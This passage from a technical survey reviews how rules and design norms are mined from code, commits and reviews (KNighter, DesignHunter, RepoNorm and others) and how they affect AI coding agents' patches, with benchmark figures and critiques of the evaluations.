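| Lucene | 37 | 1,827 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
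| Pharo | 37 | 273 | 0.49 | 0.015 |

In every project, a warning from a mined rule was more likely to be right than one from a generic rule, but most warnings still counted as wrong. The advantage shrinks when every rule counts equally, however many warnings it produces. Ant's mined rules then averaged 0.11, lower than the 0.16 for generic rules, and in Lucene the difference could be due to chance. The figures for mined rules may also be slightly too high, because the researchers tried several settings on each project and kept the most precise one that produced at least 20 rules.

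A bigger difficulty is that the paper defines a false warning from a mined rule in two ways. For the linters' rules, a warning counted as true if it disappeared at some point in the project's history, and as false if it never did. The paper gives the same definition for mined rules in one place, but in another it counts a mined rule's warning as false when programmers removed the old call and replaced it with something other than what the rule had predicted. The two definitions can give quite different results.

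Ant's rule about closing files scores poorly under the first definition, because developers fixed only 37 of its 100 warnings. But the researchers generated the warnings afterwards, so the developers never saw them and can't have rejected the other 63. The developers had written the helper to remove repeated code, so they would probably have accepted many more of the changes if somebody had offered to make them. The 37% mostly measures how much of the clean-up was finished. The same scoring can also overrate a rule, since a linter's warning disappears when somebody rewrites the method for an unrelated reason.

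An agent mainly needs to know which call to use in new code. A rule could be right about every new call and still have a low fix rate, because few people change old code that works. A fairer test would take code written after the rule emerged and count how often reviewers objected to the old call or let it through. Amazon's *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives* similarly reports that counting true negatives reveals things about a rule that fix rates and developers' feedback do not. True negatives are pieces of code that a rule checks and correctly does not flag.

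### A migration that is 30% done

Counting code and counting changes can produce opposite recommendations when a project is partway through replacing a function. Suppose a program made 100 calls to an old function, and its developers have so far replaced 30 of them, one per commit, with calls to a new one. The current code contains 70 old calls and 30 new ones, so a miner that counts calls will recommend the old function and may report the new calls as deviations. The history contains 30 replacements of old by new and none in the other direction, so a miner that counts replacements will recommend the new function.

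Hora and colleagues' method would have produced that recommendation after the second replacement. Counting calls in the current code would not favour the new call until the 51st replacement. Meanwhile, if an agent copies the majority and adds 30 calls to the old function while building new features, there will be 100 old calls again, and the migration will have dropped from 30% to 23% complete.

The replacements are not conclusive either. If the most recent one is two years old, the developers may have given up on the new function. If the new function suits only some parts of the program, they may have left the other 70 calls alone on purpose. A miner should therefore check when and where developers made the replacements and whether anybody reversed them. Even then, it may need a commit message or a maintainer's explanation to determine why the developers stopped.

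JetBrains ran into this problem with TeamCity, its server for building and testing software. *How We Taught AI Agents to See the Bigger Picture*, a March 2026 JetBrains post by Sergei Ugdyzhekov, explains that an agent that sees a pattern 100 times tends to assume it is the standard, even if the team is phasing it out. In one experiment, the team asked an agent to move several classes from an old database interface to a newer one. The code worked and the tests passed, but the agent kept the old error handling, data flow and structure around the new calls. A rule that only named the old and new calls would not have prevented this, because the agent got the calls right.

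The team first gave the agent examples of migrations that reviewers had accepted, which helped. It then studied the accepted commits and wrote rules by hand, which helped further. Finally, it built CommitAtlas, an internal tool that imports commits into a database and uses a language model to describe each one from its message and changes. Before writing code, an agent can query CommitAtlas about how to migrate from one interface to another, or how to name a service. The tool returns a short guide that draws on recent accepted changes and can include code examples and links to the original commits.

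JetBrains reports that agents using CommitAtlas follow local conventions more closely and have fewer changes rejected. It gives no figures, so we can't tell how often the guides are right or how much the tool adds to the rules the team wrote by hand. The links to commits are a sensible precaution, since a reviewer can check whether the commits support the advice.

### Checkers written from a single fix

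The counting methods all need repetition, so they can't learn a rule from a mistake that programmers have fixed only once, even if the commit message explains it perfectly. A language model can read the explanation. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a model one past bug fix from Linux and has it write a *checker*, a small program that searches the rest of the code, without running it, for the same mistake.

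One of these fixes concerned `devm_kzalloc`, a function that reserves memory for a device driver. It returns a null pointer if it fails, and using that pointer unchecked can crash the system. Developers had fixed this mistake at least six times since 2017, but no existing tool checked for it. The function's name appears over 7,000 times in Linux, so having a language model read every use would be expensive. KNighter's checker, which costs little to run, found three new bugs of this kind.

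KNighter first has the model describe the mistake, plan how to detect it, and write the checker. It then runs the checker on the affected files from just before and just after the fix, and accepts it only if it reports more problems before than after. KNighter produced valid checkers for 39 of the 61 fixes tested. Most of the failed attempts produced a checker that ran but could not distinguish the two versions, usually because it reported no problems in either.

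Passing this test was weak evidence that a checker works elsewhere. The researchers examined 79 reports from valid checkers across the kernel, and only 7 (9%) were real bugs. KNighter therefore has a second stage for checkers that produce 20 or more reports. A language model inspects five of the reports, and if more than one looks false, KNighter revises the checker. The revised version must stop giving those false alarms and still pass the test on the original fix.

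After this stage, 37 of the 39 checkers were good enough to keep. Sixteen of them reported nothing. The others, with a language model filtering their output, produced 90 reports, and people confirmed 61 of them. About 32% of the reported violations were false positives, a far lower share than for most of the older miners.

In 18 of the 29 remaining false reports, the rule was sound and the checker was looking for the right mistake in the right kind of place, but it missed details such as an earlier check on the same pointer. A rule like "check the result of `devm_kzalloc` before using it" would therefore still be good written advice for an agent, even if it produced too many false alarms for the checker to be used to block changes.

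The researchers later added 100 more fixes for null-pointer mistakes. Across both sets, the checkers found 92 new bugs, which had been in Linux for 4.3 years on average. Developers confirmed 77 of them and had fixed 57 by the time of the paper. Smatch, a checking tool written by Linux experts, found none of the confirmed bugs the researchers tested it on. Writing the checkers cost about 24 cents per fix with o3-mini, a model well behind today's best.

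Yang and colleagues don't know how many bugs the checkers missed, but they explain one likely cause. They ask the model for a narrow pattern, such as failing to check whether `devm_kzalloc` returned a null pointer, because a checker for every function that can return one would be much harder to write. The resulting checker doesn't cover the other functions, even though the same reason for checking applies to them.

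### Rules from fixes in many projects

Amazon has mined rules from recurring fixes on a larger scale. In *A Language-agnostic Framework for Mining Static Analysis Rules from Code Changes* (2023), Baker Effendi, Çirisci and colleagues collected about 4.5 million code changes from 60,000 GitHub repositories in Java, JavaScript and Python. Their system groups changes that alter the use of a library in similar ways, even when the code looks different. It keeps groups of at least three changes that come from more than one repository or commit. The idea is that if different programmers keep making the same correction, others are probably making the same mistake.

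Experts then reviewed the top-ranked groups, which took about five minutes each, and decided whether any of them justified a rule.

| Language | Groups reviewed | Rules obtained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 418 | 42 | 10% |
| JavaScript | 70 | 8 | 11% |
| Python | 147 | 12 | 8% |

About nine in ten of these groups led to no rule, even though programmers had made each change repeatedly. *Synthesizing Code Quality Rules from Examples* (Garg and Sengamedu) automates the next step by generating a rule from code changes, which supply both good and bad examples. Somebody still has to decide which groups are useful, but turning those groups into rules then takes less work.

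The resulting 62 rules went into CodeGuru Reviewer, an Amazon service that comments on proposed code changes. They cover widely used libraries and, like other rules learned across projects, are little help with a project's private functions.

In the eight-week study, the rules made more than 20,000 recommendations. Developers gave about 2,000 pieces of feedback, of which 73% (roughly 1,460) were positive. Baker Effendi and colleagues report this as developers accepting 73% of the recommendations, but a positive response was only a favourable rating, or a comment that a language-analysis model judged to be favourable, and did not require the developer to change any code. About 18,000 recommendations received no response, so the share that developers found useful could be anywhere between 7% and 97%.

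## Project norms extracted from code review and documentation

Commits record what programmers changed, but usually not the alternatives they turned down or why. *Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee et al., 2026) studied ten years of reviews of Linux's memory-management code and found that much of what reviewers explain appears in neither the source code nor the Git history. In a sample of 20 reply emails per year, 40% were mainly about design, and another 12% were about coding style, naming or documentation. Automated tools produced only 7% of the replies.

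A rule can leave no trace in a program's runs because it doesn't concern the running program, like Jinja's changelog rule, or because it concerns a choice between two pieces of code that both give the right result. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that had to clear a very large page of memory so that no old data could leak. Of the two suitable Linux functions, `folio_zero_range()` favours speed, while `folio_zero_user()` lets other tasks run in between. The reviewers asked for the second. A miner like Daikon would find a page full of zeros either way. The merged code shows which function the developers chose, but not that the choice depends on how the kernel handles interruptions.

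Tests can miss a project norm for years. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a bug in Django, a Python framework for websites, that produced duplicate database results. The first patch added a call to `distinct()` and passed the tests. Django's developers accepted it but later reverted it because it did not remove duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose `Exists()`. When the researchers gave the same issue to a coding agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the agent used `distinct()` and passed every test in the benchmark.

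### How DesignHunter turns comments into constraints

Yu and colleagues built DesignHunter to recover decisions like this one from pull requests, which are proposed changes together with their reviews. It outputs a list of *design constraints*, each describing a problem and one or more options for solving it. Each option includes a condition for when it applies and code from the original change. DesignHunter leaves out plain bug reports and simple style rules.

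A single review comment can raise several issues, and the discussion of one issue can run through several comments or pull requests. DesignHunter therefore takes the threads apart before putting them back together:

1. It splits each thread into windows of six comments. A language model lists the suggestions in each window and the reasons for them, using the previous window only as background. It drops procedural remarks such as "please rebase".
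2. It checks whether the programmer adopted each suggestion. A review comment is attached to particular lines of code, so DesignHunter compares the first version of that file with the final one. If those lines changed, a model judges whether the old code went against the suggestion and the new code follows it. For adopted suggestions, the model also writes the condition.
3. It groups similar suggestions, and a model merges each group into one constraint or splits it into several. Suggestions that nobody adopted can survive as alternative options.

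The second step helps keep one reviewer's passing idea from becoming a project rule, but it can miss suggestions that were adopted. If a reviewer comments on a function and the programmer responds by adding a test in another file, the lines the reviewer commented on may never change, and DesignHunter will record the suggestion as not adopted.

The grouping depends on a score:

similarity = 0.8 × similarity in meaning + 0.2 × closeness in the review process

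Two suggestions from the same thread have a closeness of 1, and two from different pull requests normally have 0. If their similarity in meaning is 0.7, two suggestions from the same thread score 0.76, while two from different pull requests score 0.56, below the cutoff of 0.6. Leaving aside small bonuses for shared files and nearby dates, comments from separate reviews must therefore be more similar in meaning for DesignHunter to join them. This avoids some false merges but makes it harder to recognise a rule that reviewers have repeated in different words over several years.

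DesignHunter extracted 10,885 constraints from six projects. Two experienced developers examined a random sample of 374 and judged 90.4% of them "valid for code patching". That is high precision, measured per rule, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. But "valid for code patching" is a looser standard than "every violation is an error", and there is no figure for recall.

A valid constraint is useful to an agent only if it is relevant to the task. The researchers matched constraints to issues from two existing benchmarks, producing 2,458 links. Human annotators checked every link and kept 1,787 (73%), covering 495 issues. They rejected the rest because the constraint was unrelated to the issue or was too vague or poorly supported to check. The resulting benchmark, SWE-Shield, tests whether an agent's patch respects a project's design decisions as well as whether it works.

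### Working patches that reviewers might reject

To score a patch on SWE-Shield, three language models vote on whether each constraint is satisfied, violated, or not applicable. A patch counts as fully satisfying only if at least one constraint applies and the patch satisfies every one that applies. Seven combinations of agent and model produced such patches for 33% to 50% of issues. The table shows five of these combinations, with the last two columns calculated from the published results.

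| Agent and model | Passed the tests | Fully satisfied the constraints | Satisfied, among passing patches | Satisfied, among failing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 41.5% | 35% | 42% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.7% | 50.2% | 53% | 48% |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | 70.3% | 32.6% | 36% | 24% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 41% | 35% |
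| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 42.8% | 45% | 36% |

The first two rows use harder issues than the other three, so pass rates are not comparable between the two groups. Within each row, passing the tests barely predicted whether a patch satisfied the constraints. Yu and colleagues measured this association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It never exceeded 0.12, and no result was statistically significant. However, the sample of about 250 issues per agent may have been too small to detect a modest association, and passing patches satisfied the constraints more often in four of these five rows.

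For 13% to 24% of the issues, depending on the agent, the judges found no constraint that applied, so not all of the other patches broke one. Violations were still more common than these cases for every agent. In one Django issue, the constraint was that a file-locking function should catch only `BlockingIOError`, the error that means another program holds the lock. The agents' patches caught the much broader `OSError`, which could hide other failures.

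The judges make mistakes. They agreed with human experts on 80.8% of a sample of 318 patches. The researchers also report that at least two of the three models agreed 95% of the time, but three judges choosing at random among three labels would do so 78% of the time.

Giving agents the constraints for each issue and telling them to revise their first patches helped only a little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the most, with its share of patches that violated a constraint falling from 37.15% to 30.80%. Every model still had violations in more than 30% of its patches, and all except GPT-5 passed fewer tests after revising. In one case the agent recognised that it should reuse the project's existing `min` and `max` functions, but its new patch still fell back on its own version in some situations.

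These are 2025 models, and the best current ones would probably use the advice better. But the experiment gave the agents information they might not have had in practice. Some constraints came from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue, so no miner could have found them before that review. DesignHunter also links constraints to issues by comparing the constraints with the accepted patch, which would not exist yet either. The study had no comparison group that revised its patches without seeing the constraints, so it can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of a second attempt.

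### Using only earlier reviews

Zhou and colleagues avoided this hindsight by mining Linux emails from 2021 to 2024 and testing on patches from 2025 and 2026. Their system, DesignLore, records each past decision with the alternatives, the arguments for and against them, and the reason for the outcome. Its task is to review a patch and point out the design trade-offs that human reviewers later raised.

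Past decisions are relevant fairly often. In a sample of 600 review threads, weighted by year, about 60% involved a design trade-off, and 34% had a useful precedent in an earlier thread. Three language models classified the threads by majority vote. They compared each thread with only the eight most similar earlier decisions, so they may have missed some precedents.

On the 79 trade-offs in the benchmark, DesignLore's precision over reported concerns was 0.19 and its recall was 0.41, with half credit for partial matches. The same agent without the mined decisions scored 0.14 and 0.24. Precision is low partly because the scoring counts a reasonable concern as wrong if no human reviewer raised it. Even so, a maintainer would have to read about five comments to find the equivalent of one full match with a reviewer's concern.

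Most of the gain in recall depended on how the agent used the decisions. With search access alone, its recall was 0.22, slightly lower than with no history. Recall reached 0.41 only when the agent also had to list possible concerns, look up precedents and check whether their conditions still held in the current code. The researchers didn't test that procedure without the history, so the procedure itself may account for much of the gain. Building the collection from 8,382 threads cost about $325, so cost is unlikely to stop a large project from trying it.

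### What extraction adds to a comment, and what it loses

A language model that turns a review comment into a rule usually has to generalise, and it may add things the reviewer never wrote. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, measured this in Kleene, a review tool at the Japanese company GA technologies. They examined 12 rules, focusing on the 56 clauses that Kleene had later cited as reasons for its comments. Two of the clauses appeared explicitly in the original review threads, 38 added something to what a reviewer had written, and the researchers could find no source for the other 16.

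For one rule, the reviewer had suggested a minimum and maximum number of IDs per request. The extracted rule kept these limits and added the explanation that, without a maximum, queries and external calls could grow until they overloaded the service. Two months later, Kleene cited that explanation when it flagged code that sent a notification for every record in a loop. The objection was sensible, and the developer's code changed. But the reviewer had not mentioned notifications or loops, so a maintainer who checked the thread would find no agreement on a rule about them.

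The 12 rules are not a random sample. A model classified the clauses, though one of the researchers judged its classifications sound for 11 of the rules. The additions may well be improvements. In a small experiment, Asada and colleagues gave a reviewing model the unedited thread, the extracted rule or neither. It found the expected problem in 3 of 10 cases with neither, 8 with the thread and 10 with the rule. The difference between the thread and the rule could be due to chance. In five further cases where an exception in the rule applied, the model wrongly required a change four times with the thread and twice with the rule. That comparison is somewhat biased towards the rule, since some of those exceptions came from the rule's own text.

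If a thread works nearly as well as a rule, a project could store the threads and avoid much of the work of extracting rules. It would then need a way to find the right thread for each change, which the experiment did not test, and threads take longer to read than rules.

Kleene also has a good method for deciding which review comments need a rule. It shows a model the original change without the human comment and has the model review it up to three times. If the model raises the same issue, Kleene is designed to discard the thread. The model failed to reproduce the human comment in 627 of the 974 threads tested, so roughly a third of the rules would have covered issues the model already raised without them. This filter could make an agent's instruction file much shorter.

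Citation counts are a poor guide to whether a rule is worth keeping. Over 65 days, 464 of Kleene's rules had at least one opportunity to be relevant. Kleene cited 259 of them, and 94 of those appeared in a comment that was followed by a recorded code change. But when the researchers read 79 more comments that cited 12 of the rules, 45 requested no change, and 27 of those 45 stated that the rule applied. The researchers also can't tell why Kleene never cited the other 205 rules. The right situation may not have come up, or Kleene may have failed to look at the rule.

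Merging rules can also remove details. Lin and colleagues' system, FLINT, extracted 5,211 rules from 177 Linux threads, discarded vague or redundant ones, and combined the rest into 1,029. In early trials, the model sometimes merged rules about different subjects because they overlapped slightly. It might combine a rule about concurrency in control groups with one about memory barriers, which control the order in which processors see each other's changes, and drop the details of one of them. FLINT now tries to merge only rules on the same topic, and scores each rule by how widely developers have discussed it:

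diversity = 10 × √(number of authors × number of threads)

A rule from one author in one thread scores 10, and one from three authors in three threads scores 30. FLINT merges rules that score below 30. This keeps widely discussed rules intact, but a rule that only one expert has explained is more likely to lose its details, and it may be the hardest for an agent to learn elsewhere. With these rules and the relevant source code, FLINT's reports had a false positive rate of 35%.

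Some teams still do this work by hand. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes a Microsoft team that adds a rule to its agents' instruction file when someone accepts a review comment and thinks the mistake could recur. One rule required agents to dispose of every disposable object after use, and a later one prohibited them from disposing of network clients from a shared factory. The team resolved the conflict by narrowing the first rule. In 11 recorded sessions, the agents repeated none of nine tracked mistakes after the team had written a rule against them, but the study did not measure how many they would have repeated without the rules.

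### RepoNorm: rules that a project has written down

RepoNorm, built by He and colleagues, reads a project's guides and settings as well as its source code, and produces a package of norms before an agent begins any task. It keeps the evidence for each norm separate from its rule, scope, condition and exception, because a rule may apply far from where its evidence was found. For example, a test can be evidence about a function that the whole program uses.

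RepoNorm looks for norms in two ways. The first finds explicitly stated rules. An ordinary program scans the repository for instruction files, documentation, settings and automated workflows, and a language model suggests other files that might contain rules. RepoNorm splits these files into short passages, and a model extracts candidate rules with their scopes, conditions and exceptions.

RepoNorm then confirms that any quoted text or setting is in the file, and uses a separate model call to assess whether the evidence supports the whole norm. The second check is needed because a candidate norm could include an accurate quotation, such as "For new tests, use pytest", and still wrongly cover old tests. RepoNorm also has to distinguish requirements from recommendations and plain descriptions. For example, the fact that one workflow runs a certain command does not oblige every contributor to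 run it.

### RepoNorm: conventions that exist only in the code

The second way finds conventions that no document states. RepoNorm parses the source code into an index of functions, calls and imports, and a language model describes what small units of code do. In the earlier example of Jinja's filters, RepoNorm finds that `first` and `random` both return "undefined" for an empty sequence, although one catches a `StopIteration` error and the other catches an `IndexError`. A miner that counted repeated calls could easily miss this similarity.

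From these two filters, the model hypothesizes that every filter that reduces a sequence to a single value returns "undefined" for an empty one. RepoNorm then selects the code that could confirm or refute this, using a query that lists all the functions in `src/jinja2/filters.py`. A model checks whether each function is a filter of this kind and what it returns for an empty sequence. Each function is labeled "support", "counterexample", "ineligible" or "unknown".

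Defining this *population* of functions first makes the test fairer. Without it, the model could search for further examples that fit its idea and never look at the others. RepoNorm also records how much of the population it left out:

functions found = functions inspected + functions not inspected

Suppose the query found 60 functions but RepoNorm had the budget to inspect only 40. A rule with no counterexamples among those 40 could still fail in the other 20, and the record would show that the check was incomplete.

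In Jinja, RepoNorm narrows the rule to filters that select an element, because `sum` and `join` are counterexamples to the broader version. Five filters support the narrower rule, but RepoNorm doesn't count `min` and `max` separately because they share a helper function that produces the behaviour.

Revising a rule to fit the same code that refuted it carries some risk. A model could avoid every counterexample by listing the five functions that already comply, which would be true but useless for new code. "Filters that select an element" is better because there is a reason behind it. An empty sequence has no element to select, but it does have a natural sum of zero. The narrower rule therefore suggests what a new filter should do. RepoNorm also allows only one revision at this stage, which limits how far it can adjust a hypothesis to fit the evidence.

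### Accepting, reviewing or rejecting a candidate

Both kinds of candidate then go through the same final check, in which RepoNorm may consult the project's Git history. RepoNorm uses commits to answer specific questions about a candidate it already has, whereas tools like DynaMine and KNighter derive their rules from commits. For the Jinja rule, it can check whether the filters kept their behaviour when developers moved the asynchronous versions into the same file as the ordinary ones. It limits the search to the relevant code and to a fixed budget. A past commit shows that the asynchronous version of `first` still handled empty input the same way after the move, which supports applying the rule to both versions, although the moved code doesn't count as a second, independent example.

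A language model judges the cases that need interpretation. It sees the evidence and the separate findings about the rule and its scope, but not the overall conclusion from the earlier stage, which might influence it. An ordinary program then applies fixed criteria to sort the candidates:

- **Accepted:** the current repository supports the norm, all required checks are complete, and no important conflict or uncertainty remains.
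- **Rejected:** current evidence contradicts the central rule. A candidate requiring `sum` to return "undefined" would fail in this way.
- **Review:** the rule may be sound, but its scope or conditions don't match the evidence, or an important question is still open.

Commit history alone isn't enough to accept or reject a candidate rule, so an old commit can't override what the code does now. The verifier may revise a candidate once more. For example, the filter `last` works only on sequences the program can read backwards, so a rule about all sequences needs that condition added.

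RepoNorm delivers the accepted norms as Markdown files, arranged by the part of the repository they govern. An agent editing `filters.py` can open that file's page and follow its links to the evidence. By default, the agent does not see candidates in the review group, but a developer can inspect them in a web interface and accept some. A package describes one version of the repository and can go out of date as the project changes.

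### How many norms are right, and how many are missing

He et al. evaluated RepoNorm on 14 versions of six Python projects, using two collections of norms. The first contained only the norms RepoNorm had accepted. For the second, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the undecided candidates and added some of them.

| Measure | Accepted by RepoNorm | After the automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Norms in all 14 packages | 1,990 | 6,277 |
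| Precision over rules | 86.0% (258 of 300) | 75.2% (451 of 600) |
| Reference norms fully covered | 21.9% (35 of 160) | 52.5% (84 of 160) |
| Fully or partly covered | 39.4% (63 of 160) | 78.1% (125 of 160) |

If the samples are representative, the first collection contains about 1,710 correct norms and the second about 4,720. The review would then have added roughly 4,290 norms, of which about 3,010 (70%) were correct and nearly 1,300 were incorrect. With that many errors, the additions may be worthwhile as written advice but not as checks that block changes.

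At its default setting, RepoNorm fully captures only about one in five reference norms, even though the projects are small (3,000 to 58,000 lines of text each). Because it works within fixed budgets, it could miss more in a larger repository.

Language models also had a large role in producing these numbers. The researchers compiled the reference norms with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, without consulting RepoNorm's output. GPT-5.6 Sol then served as the automated reviewer. If it tends to find the same kinds of norm in both roles, the coverage after review will be somewhat too high. GPT-6 Astra judged whether each sampled norm was correct. To check its judgment, two people independently assessed 140 of the norms. They agreed with each other on 126, and GPT-6 Astra reached the same verdict on 90% of those. This is reassuring, but a 10% error rate is not much smaller than the 11-point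 difference in precision between the two collections.

### What the norms did for agents

Few researchers have tested whether mined rules improve an agent's work. He et al. ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 121 programming tasks, each under three conditions. In the first, the agent had only the task and the repository. In the second, it also had documentation from CodeWiki, a tool that writes general descriptions of a codebase. In the third, it had the norms that RepoNorm had accepted.

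The main measure is the share of applicable norms that a patch satisfied, averaged over the tasks. *Contribution norms* cover tests, documentation, changelogs, notes in the code, style and type annotations. *Behavioural norms* cover what the program does, its public functions, compatibility and dependencies.

| Model | Norms | No added guidance | CodeWiki | RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Contribution | 33.8% | 34.8% | 49.2% |
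| DeepSeek | Behavioural | 96.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Qwen | Contribution | 32.2% | 29.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen | Behavioural | 94.8% | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| Gemini | Contribution | 25.3% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Gemini | Behavioural | 87.6% | 87.8% | 90.3% |

RepoNorm raised agents' compliance with contribution norms by 8 to 15 percentage points over no guidance, a relative increase of 32% to 45%. The confidence intervals exclude zero for all three models, and also for the comparison with CodeWiki. Agents also followed more of the norms that the task description did not mention. General documentation improved neither measure much, which suggests that agents benefit from being told which facts about a project are obligations.

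None of the changes in how well agents satisfied behavioural norms was distinguishable from chance. Agents already satisfied 88% to 96% of these norms without help, leaving little room for improvement. This is disappointing for rules like Tiktoken's repair step, where one omission can be serious, though an average over all behavioural norms could easily hide a gain on a few unusual ones.

A package covering so few of the reference norms could help this much partly because some norms apply repeatedly. The 160 reference norms applied 1,024 times across the 121 tasks, more than six times each on average, so a package that includes a common rule about changelogs or tests can improve many patches. The agents used only the smaller collection, so it is not known whether the larger one would have helped them more or distracted them with its extra errors.

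The checks of written documentation are weak because they test only whether the right place was changed, not whether the text is correct. The researchers planted 341 violations to test all their checks, which missed 39, all of them misleading documentation. But the gains in contribution norms persisted when the researchers left out the documentation checks.

RepoNorm also raised the share of patches that passed all the functional tests, from 59.5% to 68.6% for DeepSeek, from 44.6% to 52.1% for Qwen and from 30.6% to 36.4% for Gemini. None of these gains was statistically significant, even before correcting for multiple comparisons, though DeepSeek's came close. CodeWiki's documentation raised DeepSeek's pass rate to 66.9% and Gemini's to 37.2%, so any real improvement might come from having more information about the project rather than from norms in particular.

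An agent can follow many more rules and still rarely produce a patch that passes every functional test and every applicable norm check. Out of 121 tasks, DeepSeek produced 10 such patches with RepoNorm and 4 without it, Qwen produced 6 and 3, and Gemini produced 2 and 1.

Agents with RepoNorm used 34% more coding tokens and took 25% longer than agents with no added guidance, while agents with CodeWiki used 13% more tokens. Building a RepoNorm package took about nine minutes on average, but a project can reuse it for many tasks. Much of the benefit may come from the project's own contribution guide, which already contains many of the rules. The study didn't test agents that were simply told to read that guide before starting, so it's unclear how much of the gain required RepoNorm's more elaborate inference from code and history.

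## Telling an intended change from a broken rule

Suppose a miner has correctly found that a successful call to `withdraw` lowers the balance by exactly the amount requested. An agent then edits the function to also deduct a fee of 2, and a check built from the rule fails. The fee is a bug if the agent's task was to support a second currency, but if the task was to introduce a fee, the code is right and the rule is out of date. The check fails the same way in both cases because it compares the code with the rule and has no information about the task.

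A violated rule can therefore mean three things. The change may be a *regression*, an unintended loss of behaviour that the project requires, in which case the agent should fix its code. The rule may have been false all along, like the minimum deposit of 35 that Daikon inferred from a test, and somebody should delete it. Or the violation may come from an *intended change*, made to alter what the rule describes, and then the rule needs updating. An agent that wrongly trusts the rule may take the fee out again and fail its task. It may also delete a real protection if it wrongly dismisses a rule.

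### Why better mining is not enough

The numbers in this example are invented. A project checks 1,000 changes against its mined rules. Of these, 20 break a true rule by mistake, and the checks catch 16. Another 50 deliberately alter behaviour that a true rule covers, and the checks flag all 50. A further 19 changes do nothing wrong, but the checks flag them because of false rules.

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | If no rule were false | If, in addition, the checks caught every breach |
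|---|---|---|---|
| Real breach | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Intended change | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| False rule | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 85 | 66 | 70 |
| Precision over violations | 19% | 24% | 29% |

Removing every false rule raises precision by only five points. Even a perfect miner would leave it at 29%, because the alerts about intended changes all come from true rules. If the project kept its false rules but could recognise every intended change, 16 of 35 alerts (46%) would be real breaches. Finding more true rules could even lower precision, because they would cover more behaviour that someone will later want to change.

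The imbalance between intended changes and regressions seems realistic. *DiffTestGen* (2026) describes a tool that has a language model write tests to expose differences in behaviour before and after a pull request. The researchers examined 70 pull requests in which only their tool had found a difference. A language model classified 7 of these as regressions, and the researchers confirmed 5. There may have been more, because the model looked at no more than five tests per pull request and the researchers checked only those 7. But most of the differences were probably intended, as one would expect when programmers edit code to change what it does.

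### Mining again after the change

The simplest remedy is to run the miner on the new version and show a reviewer how the rules differ. In the example, the rule would change from "new balance = old balance − amount" to "new balance = old balance − amount − 2". A reviewer who expected a fee of 2 could quickly approve that, and would also notice if rules about an unrelated function had changed.

The new behaviour can become the rule even if it is wrong. If the agent had charged the fee twice, the miner would report a reduction of 4, and a careless reviewer would make that the requirement by approving it. When a programmer later corrected the mistake, the correction would be flagged as a violation. An agent allowed to approve its own new rules would have this problem constantly.

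*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) names the possible outcomes when a language model writes tests from changed code. The researchers run each test on a faulty version of the program and on a correct one.

| | Passes on the correct version | Fails on the correct version |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails on the faulty version** | Fault-revealing | Invalid |
| **Passes on the faulty version** | Weak | Fault-enforcing |

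A test that enforces a fault passes while the fault is present and raises a false alarm once somebody fixes it. The rule that `withdraw` takes an extra 4 would behave the same way.

Some projects already use a similar method for a program's output. They save a copy of the output, compare each new run with it, and replace the copy when a difference is intentional. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write tests that reproduce reported bugs, includes a case from Catch2, a testing framework for C++. The agent wrote four tests for one bug that all failed before the official fix and passed after it. But Catch2 compares a summary of its test results with a saved copy, and the new tests raised the number of test cases in that summary from 409 to 411, so the comparison failed and the benchmark marked the agent's work as unsuccessful. Maintainers who have to approve many harmless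 differences like this one may eventually approve a harmful one without reading it.

### Reporting only what got worse

Another approach treats the old version as the standard and reports only new problems. Many commercial checking tools do this in a simple way, by storing the old version's warnings and hiding any that reappear in the new one. They match warnings by line number, type and message.

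*Verification Modulo Versions* (Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues, 2014) pointed out how easily matching warnings between versions of a program goes wrong. Suppose a tool has hidden a warning about line 20, and a programmer inserts a new, faulty line just above it. The new line is now line 20 and the old one is line 21. If the tool matches by line number alone, it will hide the new warning and report the old one again.

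Their method carries conditions, rather than warnings, from the old version of a program to the new one. It infers what the old version needed from its surroundings to work, inserts those conditions into the new version as assumptions, and reports whatever still fails. In one of their examples, a program gets a number `y` from another function and later asserts that `y` is positive. The old version is safe as long as the function returns a positive number. The new version subtracts 2 from `y` before the same assertion, so it would fail if the function returned 1. The method reports a regression even though the text of the assertion hasn't changed. If the new version instead asserts that the result is greater than −12, the method gives no warning, because the assertion holds for every positive return value.

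The meaning of the result depends on whether the condition is sufficient or necessary. A *sufficient* condition guarantees that the old version works. If the new version can fail even under that condition, it requires more from its surroundings than the old one did. A *necessary* condition holds in every successful run of the old version. If the new version has no failures under a necessary condition, it is correct relative to the old version. Logozzo and colleagues implemented the approach with necessary conditions, partly because good ones are easier to infer, so the absence of warnings from their tool is more informative than a warning. On the three largest projects in ActorFx, an open-source codebase, the tool cut the number of warnings to investigate by 72.6%. It attaches the conditions to function calls, which are less likely than line numbers to change when the code is edited.

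This is useful for hiding old problems, but "worse" is still defined by the existing assertions. If the code asserted that a withdrawal takes exactly the amount requested, the method would report the new fee as a regression, even if the fee was the purpose of the change.

### Security patches as a test case

Comparing versions should work best when a change is supposed to alter very little. A security patch, for example, should block an attack and leave everything else as it was. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) therefore uses the vulnerable program as the reference. The patched program should behave the same way on any input that the vulnerable program handles without crashing.

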